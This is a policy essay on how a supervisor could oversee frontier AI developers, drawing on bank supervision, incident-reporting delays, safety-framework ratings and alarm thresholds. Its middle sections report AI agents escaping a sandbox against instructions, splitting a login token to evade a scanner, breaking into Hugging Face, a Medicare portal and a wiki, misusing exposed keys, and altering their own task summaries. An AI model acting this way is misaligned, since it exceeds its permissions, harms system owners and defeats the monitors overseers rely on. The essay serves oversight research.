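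Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer too. An earlier version defined one danger level partly as AI accelerating research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. The company also stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions. Neither company published a clear justification. Each may have found its original wording impractical, or may follow stricter rules internally than it publishes. Still, a supervisor could reasonably demand an explanation when a developer deletes a threshold that its model has just exceeded.

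Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. Suppose a safety team has 40 members, each with a 15% chance of leaving in an ordinary year. On average, six will leave, but there is about a 7% chance that ten or more will leave even if nothing is wrong. The reasons people give are more informative than the number who leave, if they are free to give them. In the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Many other developers say little in their frameworks about protecting employees who speak up.

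Overruled safety advice may be the most revealing sign of weak governance, but it usually isn't made public. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders make decisions without involving its internal safety committee. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the public does not know whether anyone advised stopping the hacking test that staff let continue on 27 June 2026. A supervisor would need access to written safety recommendations and the reasons for rejecting them.

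### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known change to a safety policy. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 removed that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another company developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because the "incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A pause by one careful company might achieve little if its rivals carried on, and people who favour flexible policies add that rigid commitments can distort how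 a company assesses risk.

Critics of relative standards worry that if every developer measures itself against the least careful competitor, a single company that lowers its standards gives all the others a reason to follow. Anthropic did publish extensive reasons for its change, which makes the decision easier to challenge than the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's removal of the promise has so far been a poor guide to whether it would ever slow down, since later in 2026 the company chose to postpone training its next generation of models. But a supervisor cannot rely on a voluntary delay as it could on a promise with stated conditions. The removal was therefore a reason to examine what would now lead the company to stop, even if it was weak evidence that the company had become reckless.

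### Outside ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a research organisation, produced the most detailed ratings of these policies. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). It based the criteria on the risk-management framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the ratings. The overall score weights four areas equally. The table shows scores for five leading developers and the median for all 12 companies.

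| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework before February 2026, which still included the promise to pause. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% in governance, so many of the missing safeguards already exist somewhere in the industry. For example, only Anthropic documented a senior executive dedicated to overseeing its framework, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

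The ranking depends partly on the weights. If risk analysis counted double, OpenAI would lead with 32.2% to Anthropic's 31.6%. Rankings differ even more between raters. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also considers evidence beyond the written frameworks. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

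SaferAI's researchers did not test whether their scores predict harm, and the events of 2026 are only a crude check. OpenAI came second of the 12 companies, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. xAI scored lowest for treating risks, and users of its chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people who had not consented. These incidents neither confirm nor refute the ratings. OpenAI runs more capable models than most of the other companies, which gives it more opportunities for a serious incident, and outside investigators examined the July attack in unusual detail.

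Properly testing whether the scores are related to incidents would require comparable incident records for all 12 companies. With so few companies, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58, in either direction, to be statistically significant, so a real but moderate relationship could easily be missed. The ratings also measure whether a company has written down a practice, not whether the company follows it or does it well. A supervisor could use a low score to decide what to inspect, but has no evidence that a company scoring 20% is more dangerous than one scoring 30%.

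### Subjective ratings and political pressure

The political mood can influence judgements about managers. In 2006, US bank supervisors proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Tarullo also cites a study that found that examiners were stricter after periods of stress and more lenient during expansions. A management rating may therefore be most generous while risks are building.

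A supervisor of AI developers could face similar pressure to go easy on a national champion, or to punish a company that had offended the government. Fines for broken promises give developers a reason to promise less and use vaguer words. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

The case for watching governance anyway is that managers' decisions help cause later failures. The decision to let OpenAI's test continue left the agents free to carry out the later attack on Hugging Face, while a test score would have been the same whatever staff decided. A supervisor that waits for poor management to show up in financial results or incidents loses much of the available lead time.

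A supervisor can reduce subjectivity by relying on dated events instead of an overall rating. It could respond when a senior safety post has been vacant for 90 days, when a developer misses a promised publication date, or when a developer deletes a capability threshold shortly after exceeding it. If Silicon Valley Bank's risk post was vacant continuously for more than half of the bank's last year, a 90-day trigger would have fired at least three months before the bank failed.

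Companies could evade such rules by appointing a compliant safety officer or publishing an empty report on time. A well-intentioned company can also have a vacancy or a late report, so the first response should be mild, as with incident reports, such as requiring a written explanation and interviewing safety staff. An inspector would still have to judge whether the explanation is convincing, but a political appointee would find it harder to ignore a publicly recorded missed deadline than to soften a confidential rating.

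## Reporting delays and models used inside the company

A supervisor can act on a deleted threshold, a vacant safety post, a test score or a near miss only after learning of it. A signal that appears months before a harm becomes a lagging indicator if the report arrives after the harm. Bank supervisors collect much of their information on a fixed schedule, and economists have measured how quickly it goes out of date. AI developers have to tell outsiders much less, especially while they are using a new model only internally. In 2026, outsiders learned of several serious events at that stage only months after they happened.

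### How quickly bank examinations go out of date

In the 1990s, supervisors waited 45 to 70 days after the end of each quarter for checked figures from banks' accounts, so a loan that went bad on the first day of a quarter could take 136 to 161 days to appear in their data. Examiners who visited a bank might find such a loan sooner, but the 1991 law generally required a full examination only once a year, or every 18 months for small, healthy banks.

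Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, measured how long an examiner's rating stays useful. They checked how well the ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 predicted the 244 failures between April 1988 and March 1990. For comparison, they built a statistical model from seven ratios in the banks' quarterly accounts, such as capital, earnings and overdue loans. The table shows the share of later failures that came from the 10% of banks each method ranked worst.

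| Age of the ratings included | Examiners' ratings | Statistical model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latest quarter only | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 73% | 86% |
| All ages | 74% | 88% |
| Only those older than four quarters | 59% | 95% |

Examiners' ratings were as accurate as the model for two quarters, then became less accurate than it. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) later also found that the accuracy of ratings declines noticeably from the second or third quarter. Age may not explain the whole decline, because examiners visit troubled banks more often, so banks with old ratings differ from banks with new ones. But the model identified 95% of the failures among the banks with the oldest ratings, so the danger was visible in accounts that supervisors already had.

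The model could not replace examiners, though. They make banks admit losses, which improves the accounts that the model uses.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, found that examinations stay useful for longer, partly because they asked a different question. Using ratings from 1989 to 1995, they tested whether an old rating helped predict a bank's next rating when its current accounts were already taken into account. It did for six to twelve quarters. In 1990, a model using only the accounts correctly predicted about 67% of new ratings at banks whose last examination was up to six quarters old. Adding the old rating raised this to about 75%. At banks with older examinations, both versions were right about 40% of the time.

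For banks that examiners had last rated 3 or worse, the rating stopped being useful after three to six quarters. Ratings also became outdated faster in years when the whole industry was in trouble. A supervisor's information therefore goes out of date fastest when the supervisor most needs it, which is a reason for an escalation ladder to require more frequent reports at each step.

A test result for an AI model does not go out of date in quite this way, because the model's weights stay the same, although better tools may later get more out of it. The supervisor's knowledge of the company becomes outdated instead, since the company may already be using a newer model. Anthropic released two leading models less than two months apart in autumn 2026, so an annual examination could miss several. An AI supervisor also has no equivalent of quarterly accounts between examinations.

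### What outsiders can see before release

A developer trains a model, usually lets its own staff and agents use it, and then may or may not release it to customers. Current rules give outsiders an uneven view of these stages:

| Stage | What developers must disclose | What outsiders can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | EU: a notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or foreseeing it | What the model can do |
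| Internal deployment | California: summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Events between summaries, and risks the developer did not assess |
| Release | California and EU: documents about the model and its risks | How the model behaved while only staff were using it |
| After release | California and EU: reports of certain serious incidents | Incidents that fall outside the legal definitions |

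A three-month interval can be longer than the stage it covers. Suppose staff use a model for 60 days before release, and that this period is equally likely to begin on any day of a 91-day reporting cycle. The chance that the developer releases the model before the next summary is due is

$$\frac{91-60}{91} \approx 34\%$$

The supervisor would then read about the risks of internal use after customers already had the model.

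### The pause that outsiders learned of afterwards

A model can do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods misbehaved when a limited group of staff used it. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not revealed these kinds of misbehavior.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the competition's rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission,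 but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner could not detect the whole token. A control that checks one action at a time can miss this kind of evasion because each step may look acceptable.

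OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access.

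All of this happened several weeks before OpenAI published its account. A supervisor who relied on that account would have learned of the failures, the pause and the restart all at once, too late to influence any decision about them.

OpenAI also wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since the restart. By then, one of its internal agents had already broken into an Australian government website, but the company did not find out until August. That agent may have used a different model, but the absence of observed problems is still weak evidence when a developer has not finished searching its records. OpenAI acknowledged later in the summer that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

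### How long disclosure took in 2026

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

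OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs and recorded it internally by 12 August. It emailed the government agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The table compares this case with others that companies disclosed in 2026. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the dates for the exposed key and the altered summaries, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives the date for the uploaded file. Where only a month is known, the total is a range.

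| Event | Happened | Company learned | Disclosed | Days to learn | Days to disclose | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | – | – | 320–350 |
| Anthropic models breach outside systems during tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July | – | – | 91–120 |
| Google's Gemini breaches outside systems during tests | May | Unclear | September | – | – | 93–152 |
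| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 55 | 29 | 84 |
| OpenAI model adds improper instructions to its own task summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | 22 | 38 | 60 |

The Medicare row ends with the private email to the agency, and the others end with public disclosure or confirmation. The cases are not a representative sample, because OpenAI chose which incidents to publish on 16 September and the table cannot include incidents that remain secret. Some cases became public only because outsiders reported them. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported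 it in September.

The exposed key shows how a leading indicator can become a lagging one. An internal model was looking for earnings figures when it found access keys that other people had left in public code, and it used one without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, 47 days before agents used exposed access codes in the attack on Hugging Face. It published the finding 114 days after discovery:

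$$47 - 114 = -67$$

The public therefore learned of the earlier misuse 67 days after the attack. A private report within 15 days would have reached a supervisor 32 days before the attack. The supervisor might not have foreseen an attack, but could have asked OpenAI what prevented its other agents from using credentials they found online.

Delays also occur after a company reports a problem. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a public mailbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. The agency's security team saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email.

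The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, which happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it, and the government took five to respond. The government had not noticed the break-in on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Hugging Face's staff did notice the attack on their systems, which helps explain why OpenAI's role in it became public within ten days.

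### When the clock starts

Deadlines in reporting laws mostly run from when a developer learns of an incident. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed this code, although the company said no clear standard existed for reporting misaligned behaviour.

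| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered, but most kinds of incident count only after harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor described it on signing | 72 hours | Builds on California's approach |
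| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware of a serious incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for some other harms | Uncertain for a model that is not yet on the EU market |

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill in November, would also allow 72 hours.

If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare break-in and started on 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 58 days after the break-in. About two thirds of the original 84-day delay came before OpenAI knew of the incident, and none of these deadlines would have shortened that part. They might even lengthen it, because a developer can avoid triggering the deadline by not searching its records.

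A supervisor could also set a deadline for searching, for example by requiring developers to review each agent's run within 14 days and report a suspected break-in within another three. Under that rule, the agency would have heard about the Medicare break-in by 5 July if the review had caught it. But the reviews would also produce many false alarms, which someone would have to check. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in a million would produce 2,000 of them in two billion runs.

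If the reporting period starts only when the developer has "determined" that an incident occurred, a slow investigation postpones the report. A supervisor could ask for a brief notice as soon as the developer reasonably suspects an incident, and a full account later. The first notice would sometimes be wrong, so it should not lead to a penalty or a public announcement.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, adds a voluntary timetable for telling the public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones. For complex cases, OpenAI intends only to give an initial notice "as soon as possible". These include cases that affect another organisation,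 so the incidents most likely to need a supervisor's attention have the loosest deadline.

A good reason to delay public disclosure of these cases is that an announcement could show criminals how to attack a system that is still online and vulnerable, as the Medicare portal was in August. That reason does not apply to confidential reports to the system's owner or to a supervisor, so the law could set a short deadline for those reports and a longer one for publication.

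### People and data inside the company

A supervisor with staff assigned permanently to a developer would not have to wait for a formal report. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If 20 people supervised each of six AI developers and each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be

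$$20 \times 6 \times \$400{,}000 = \$48 \text{ million}$$

That is about 0.5% of the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone spent on computing for research in 2025. Fees on developers could cover it, as fees on banks fund many bank supervisors. Finding 120 people who understand the technology and will work for a public salary would probably be harder than raising the money.

They would not all need to work at the company's offices. UK bank supervisors do most of their work remotely, and most of an AI developer's records are digital. Access to meetings and internal messages matters more than location. A team with such access could have learned of OpenAI's pause on the day it began, and questioned the restart before it happened. In June it could not have reported the Medicare break-in, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it, but it could have pressed the company to search its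 records sooner.

Developers can also apply the same idea voluntarily by hosting embedded evaluators, who are independent testers working inside the company. Anthropic committed to this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same. Earlier outside visits were short. One at OpenAI, after the attack on Hugging Face, lasted six days.

Before a model's release, embedded evaluators could provide information like METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR already worked with developers before the September pledges, so the estimate doesn't show that the pledges changed anything. Evaluators also cannot order a company to stop using a model, as a supervisor could, and the company that invites them can narrow their access or ask them to leave.

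Automatic data feeds would be faster than either. US securities firms already send records of their trades to an industry body, whose software searches them for signs of manipulation. A developer could send a daily count of its agents' attempts to leave a sandbox, the names of the models its staff are using, and any unresolved alerts. This would cut the reporting delay to about a day for anything the developer's monitors detect.

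A feed works only for events that someone has thought to define. If a monitor misses a break-in, the feed will show zero. Developers could also reclassify events to keep the numbers low, so supervisors would still need to inspect the underlying logs periodically.

Employees can report problems that a feed omits. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a possible incident, but company staff then decide whether to disclose it. A supervisor could require the developer to forward every flag automatically. Most would be minor, but the supervisor would know how many the company had dismissed.

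SB 53 protects whistleblowers mainly if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. That could leave out an engineer on another team who sees an agent misusing a password. Wider protection would lead to more mistaken complaints and some motivated by grudges, and it would help only if someone inside the company noticed the problem.

### Secrecy, security and closeness to the company

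Developers can reasonably worry that supervisors will leak trade secrets. But a supervisor rarely needs the most valuable ones, such as details of training algorithms, to find out whether an agent has left its sandbox. Bank examiners have long handled confidential information, and they face legal penalties if they disclose it.

When reports are confidential, outsiders cannot see whether the supervisor acted on them. Governments may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment. While Australian officials were investigating the Medicare break-in, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about it without the other's consent. A law could require the supervisor to publish each serious report after a fixed period, with technical details removed, unless a court agreed to a longer delay.

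Security is a stronger objection. Each additional person with access to a model's weights creates another possible way for them to be stolen, and a central database of unresolved weaknesses at every developer would attract foreign spies. Supervisors can reduce the risk by leaving weights and detailed logs on the company's systems and examining them there. A data feed can consist mostly of counts and dates, but even those would reveal something about a developer's progress, so the supervisor would need security at least as good as the companies'.

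The longer supervisors work with one company, the more likely they are to adopt its view of the risks or to hope for a job there. AI developers can pay far more than a government, which makes those jobs more tempting. Moving staff to a different company every few years would help, as would a waiting period before they can join a developer they have supervised. But rotation also reduces the team's knowledge of the company's systems, which is the main benefit of a dedicated team, so staff should move at different times.

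A separate group at the supervisor's headquarters could review the evidence without meeting the company's managers every week. If the resident team wanted to ignore a trigger and waive a restriction, it would have to explain why in writing and get this group's agreement before the deadline for acting.

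## Setting thresholds and combining signals

A signal that reaches the supervisor in time may still be a false alarm. Restricting a harmless model costs its developer money and takes a useful tool away from customers, while leaving a dangerous model alone risks the harm that restrictions are meant to prevent. How much evidence a supervisor needs before acting depends on how the damage from these two mistakes compares.

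### When an alarm justifies a restriction

Let $C$ be the cost of a needless restriction, $M$ the cost of failing to restrict when harm is coming, and $p$ the probability of harm given what the supervisor knows. Restricting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and holding back has an expected cost of $pM$. The supervisor should therefore restrict when

$$pM > (1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

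Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, derive the same rule for warnings of financial crises. A supervisor who acts when the probability of harm reaches 20% in effect treats a missed harm as four times as bad as a false alarm. The rule assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that restrictions always work.

The probability of harm after an alarm can be much lower than the test's accuracy suggests. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models (2%) would cause severe harm, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 16 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

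$$\frac{16}{16+98} \approx 14\%$$

If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the supervisor should restrict a flagged model. If it is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the supervisor should not. The table gives the total loss under each of three policies for all 1,000 models, in multiples of $C$.

| Policy | Missed harm costs 5 times as much | Missed harm costs 50 times as much |
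|---|---:|---:|
| Never restrict | 100 | 1,000 |
| Restrict flagged models | 118 | 298 |
| Restrict every model | 980 | 980 |

If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the 2% base rate of dangerous models is just above the threshold for restriction, so a supervisor without a test should restrict every model. The test helps mainly by clearing harmless models, since a model that passes has only a 0.45% chance of being dangerous. The test affects the decision only if a missed harm is between about 6 and 220 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the supervisor should leave models unrestricted even when they fail the test. Above it, even models that pass are risky enough to restrict.

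### Combining two signals

The supervisor could add a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are unrelated to the first's. It could then act when either test raises an alarm, or only when both do.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One test | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Either of two tests | 96% | 19% | 9% |
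| Both tests | 64% | 1% | 57% |

Pairing a test with a second one can make it useful even if it was useless alone. At 50 to 1, acting on either alarm is best and lowers the total loss from 298 to 226. At 5 to 1, the supervisor should wait for both alarms, which lowers the total loss to 46, less than half the loss from never restricting.

Treating either alarm as sufficient still ignores whether one or both tests raised an alarm. The chance of danger is 0.1% if neither test raises an alarm, 3.5% if exactly one does and 57% if both do. A supervisor with several possible restrictions can respond differently to one alarm and to two.

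These gains shrink if the tests tend to be wrong about the same models. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well in two different misbehaviour tests, so both miss it. Two hacking tests may both overrate a model that solves artificial exercises but fails against real defences. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous models and among harmless ones, requiring both alarms catches 72% of dangerous models and flags 5.5% of harmless ones. The chance that a model flagged by both is dangerous then falls from 57% to 21%.

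A less accurate signal of a different kind can be more useful than a second test of the same kind. Suppose the new signal flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's. A model flagged by both then has a 33% chance of being dangerous. A supervisor that already has a good hacking test may therefore learn more from records of what a developer's agents do at work than from another hacking test.

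### Combined measures for banks

GAO's 2011 model of bank failures combined several signals, including capital and bad loans. Using data for early 2008, it estimated an average chance of failure within a year of about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering prompt corrective action (PCA), and about 3% for healthy banks. Examiners' composite ratings averaged 2.13 for these failed banks and 1.75 for healthy ones, both well below the 3 at which supervisors usually act.

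A cost-based threshold works only if the probabilities match how often the event happens. A supervisor could not use GAO's 20% directly in the cost rule, because failures were unusually common in the sample. If the odds of failure in the sample were ten times the odds among all banks, the 20% would correspond to about 2.4% and the 3% to about 0.3%. After this correction, the model would still rank the banks in the same order, but a threshold of 17% would miss the typical failing bank.

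Of the 29 specialists GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change PCA. Their highest-ranked option was to vary the capital thresholds with each bank's risk profile, so that a bank with concentrated lending would face restrictions at a higher capital ratio. An AI supervisor could similarly set a lower alert score on a hacking test for a model with open internet access.

GAO also warned that healthy banks might take costly and unnecessary measures to avoid a trigger. The burden of a sensitive trigger therefore includes precautions taken by companies that never set it off.

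### Scoring early warnings

Economists who look for early signs of financial trouble face the same choice between missed and false alarms. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *‘Real Time’ Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, score an indicator with a loss function:

$$L = \theta \times \text{share of dangerous periods missed} + (1-\theta) \times \text{share of safe periods flagged}$$

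A higher $\theta$ puts more weight on missed alarms. A policymaker who ignores the indicator can choose the smaller of two losses: $\theta$ from never acting or $1-\theta$ from always acting. The indicator's usefulness is how much it reduces the loss below the smaller of these.

They tested 89 indicators on 18 rich countries between 1979 and 2002, looking for booms in share and property prices that damaged the economy afterwards. When both errors had equal weight, the best indicator was a measure of how far worldwide private lending exceeded its trend. It gave a warning in 82% of the quarters that came within a year and a half before a costly boom, and in 32% of the other quarters:

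$$L = 0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.25$$

Ignoring the indicator would have given a loss of 0.5, so its usefulness was 0.25. When $\theta$ was 0.8, the best indicator's usefulness was only 0.07, because a policymaker who cares that much about missed alarms does nearly as well by always acting.

A $\theta$ of 0.8 may sound right for catastrophic AI risk, but $\theta$ also depends on how rare the harm is. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show how to convert between the two approaches. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

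$$\theta = \frac{\pi M}{\pi M + (1-\pi)C}$$

In the earlier example, with a 2% base rate and a missed harm 50 times as bad as a false alarm, $\theta$ is about 0.5, the value at which warnings are most useful. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, $\theta$ rises to 0.95. Someone who believes missed harms are that bad should demand permanent restrictions or a far more accurate test, rather than a better threshold on the current test.

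Combining indicators helped less than it would have if the indicators were independent. Alessi and Detken found that, for eight euro-area countries, when a second indicator based on interest rates had to confirm the lending signal, false alarms fell from 14% to 9% of safe quarters and correct warnings fell from 63% to 60% of dangerous quarters. With $\theta$ at 0.4, usefulness rose by only 0.02.

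The approach gave mixed results when applied to the years just before the 2008 crisis. One version of the lending indicator gave a warning in 7 of the 11 quarters from early 2005 to autumn 2007. Another version, which differed only in how it compared the latest figure with past ones, gave none. A supervisor who writes a trigger into law has to specify such details, because they can determine whether there is a warning at all.

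Fitting a threshold to a few past crises is also unreliable. In one simulation, Sarlin and von Schweinitz generated 100 observations in which the indicators had no connection to the crises, and the best-fitting threshold still appeared slightly useful. They recommend fixing the threshold in advance, based only on how harmful missed crises are relative to false alarms. In further simulations, thresholds fixed this way did better on new data on average, although the difference was usually not statistically significant. With a fixed threshold, a new alarm also reflects a change in the danger rather than a recalculated threshold.

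*ASRI* (2026), a warning index for cryptocurrency markets, shows how the choice of threshold can depend on a single event. At a threshold of 50, the index warned of three of four crises and produced 109 days of false alarms. At 70, it warned of two crises and produced 7 days of false alarms. The lower threshold is better if missing one more crisis would do more harm than 102 extra days of false alarms, but four crises are too few to tell whether the same trade-off would hold for the next one.

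### The Basel credit gap

The Basel rules connect an early indicator to a requirement through the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up while lending grows too fast and can use when losses arrive. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, explains the idea behind the indicator: lending that grows much faster than the economy is a sign of excess. The credit gap $G$ is total lending as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-term trend. Under the formula in the BIS's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer*, the suggested buffer $b$ is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, and reaches its maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. In between,

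$$b = 2.5\% \times \frac{G-2}{8}$$

If lending is 126% of GDP and the trend is 120%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, but concedes that many criticisms have merit. Critics doubt the gap's accuracy in emerging economies and point to problems in measuring it.

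National authorities have used the gap less than its record might justify. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, find that when European authorities set their buffers, they did not follow the Basel formula or rely on the alternative indicators that a European risk board had recommended. The formula was only a guide, and the authorities may have had good reasons to depart from it, but publishing a reliable indicator did not ensure that they would act on it.

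The buffer's timing would also suit AI badly. According to the BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to adjust, while a decrease takes effect immediately. This makes sense for banks, which need to use their capital as soon as a crisis begins. An AI supervisor needs to tighten quickly and release slowly, because developers would release several generations of models during a year's notice.

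Regulators have since accepted that some shocks come without a lending boom. The BIS now allows a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold even when risks seem ordinary. Supervisors can then release it after a sudden shock. The equivalent for AI developers would be a permanent minimum of secure storage, monitoring and tested shutdown procedures that applied before any trigger fired.

### Estimating risk without a history of disasters

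Bank supervisors can check their models against thousands of failures, but an AI supervisor has no comparable record of catastrophes. Suppose six developers have worked at the frontier for three years without one. If they all face the same constant risk, those 18 developer-years rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 15% a year:

$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 15\%$$

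The true risk could be far below or far above the 2% threshold. Even after five disasters, a supervisor would know little about how well a signal worked. If it had preceded four of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

A supervisor can ask experts for a probability instead, but then has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The median is 2% and the average is 5.5%. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 4.8%, so only the average is high enough to justify a restriction. The average is the right figure for calculating expected loss if all five experts are equally credible, but it lets one alarmed expert dominate the result.

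Near misses provide some real evidence, although scoring them requires guesses about how likely the remaining protections were to fail. Scenario models break a possible attack into steps and estimate each one. This makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but a model cannot include a route to disaster that nobody has imagined. The same experts often supply the numbers for all three methods, so the methods are not independent.

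For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions about AI but not settle them. They worry, among other things, that a strict limit on estimated risk would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

Older industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules allow no more than a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. The UK nuclear regulator treats a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The wide range between those two limits leaves room for judgement, which would suit AI better than a single limit.

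A rough probability can be enough if the decision is the same across the whole plausible range. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.80}{0.10}$$

If the base rate is between 0.5% and 5%, the probability after an alarm is between 4% and 30%. At 50 to 1, the whole range is above the 2% threshold, so the supervisor can restrict without a more precise base rate. At 5 to 1, the 17% threshold falls inside the range, so a more precise base rate could change the decision.

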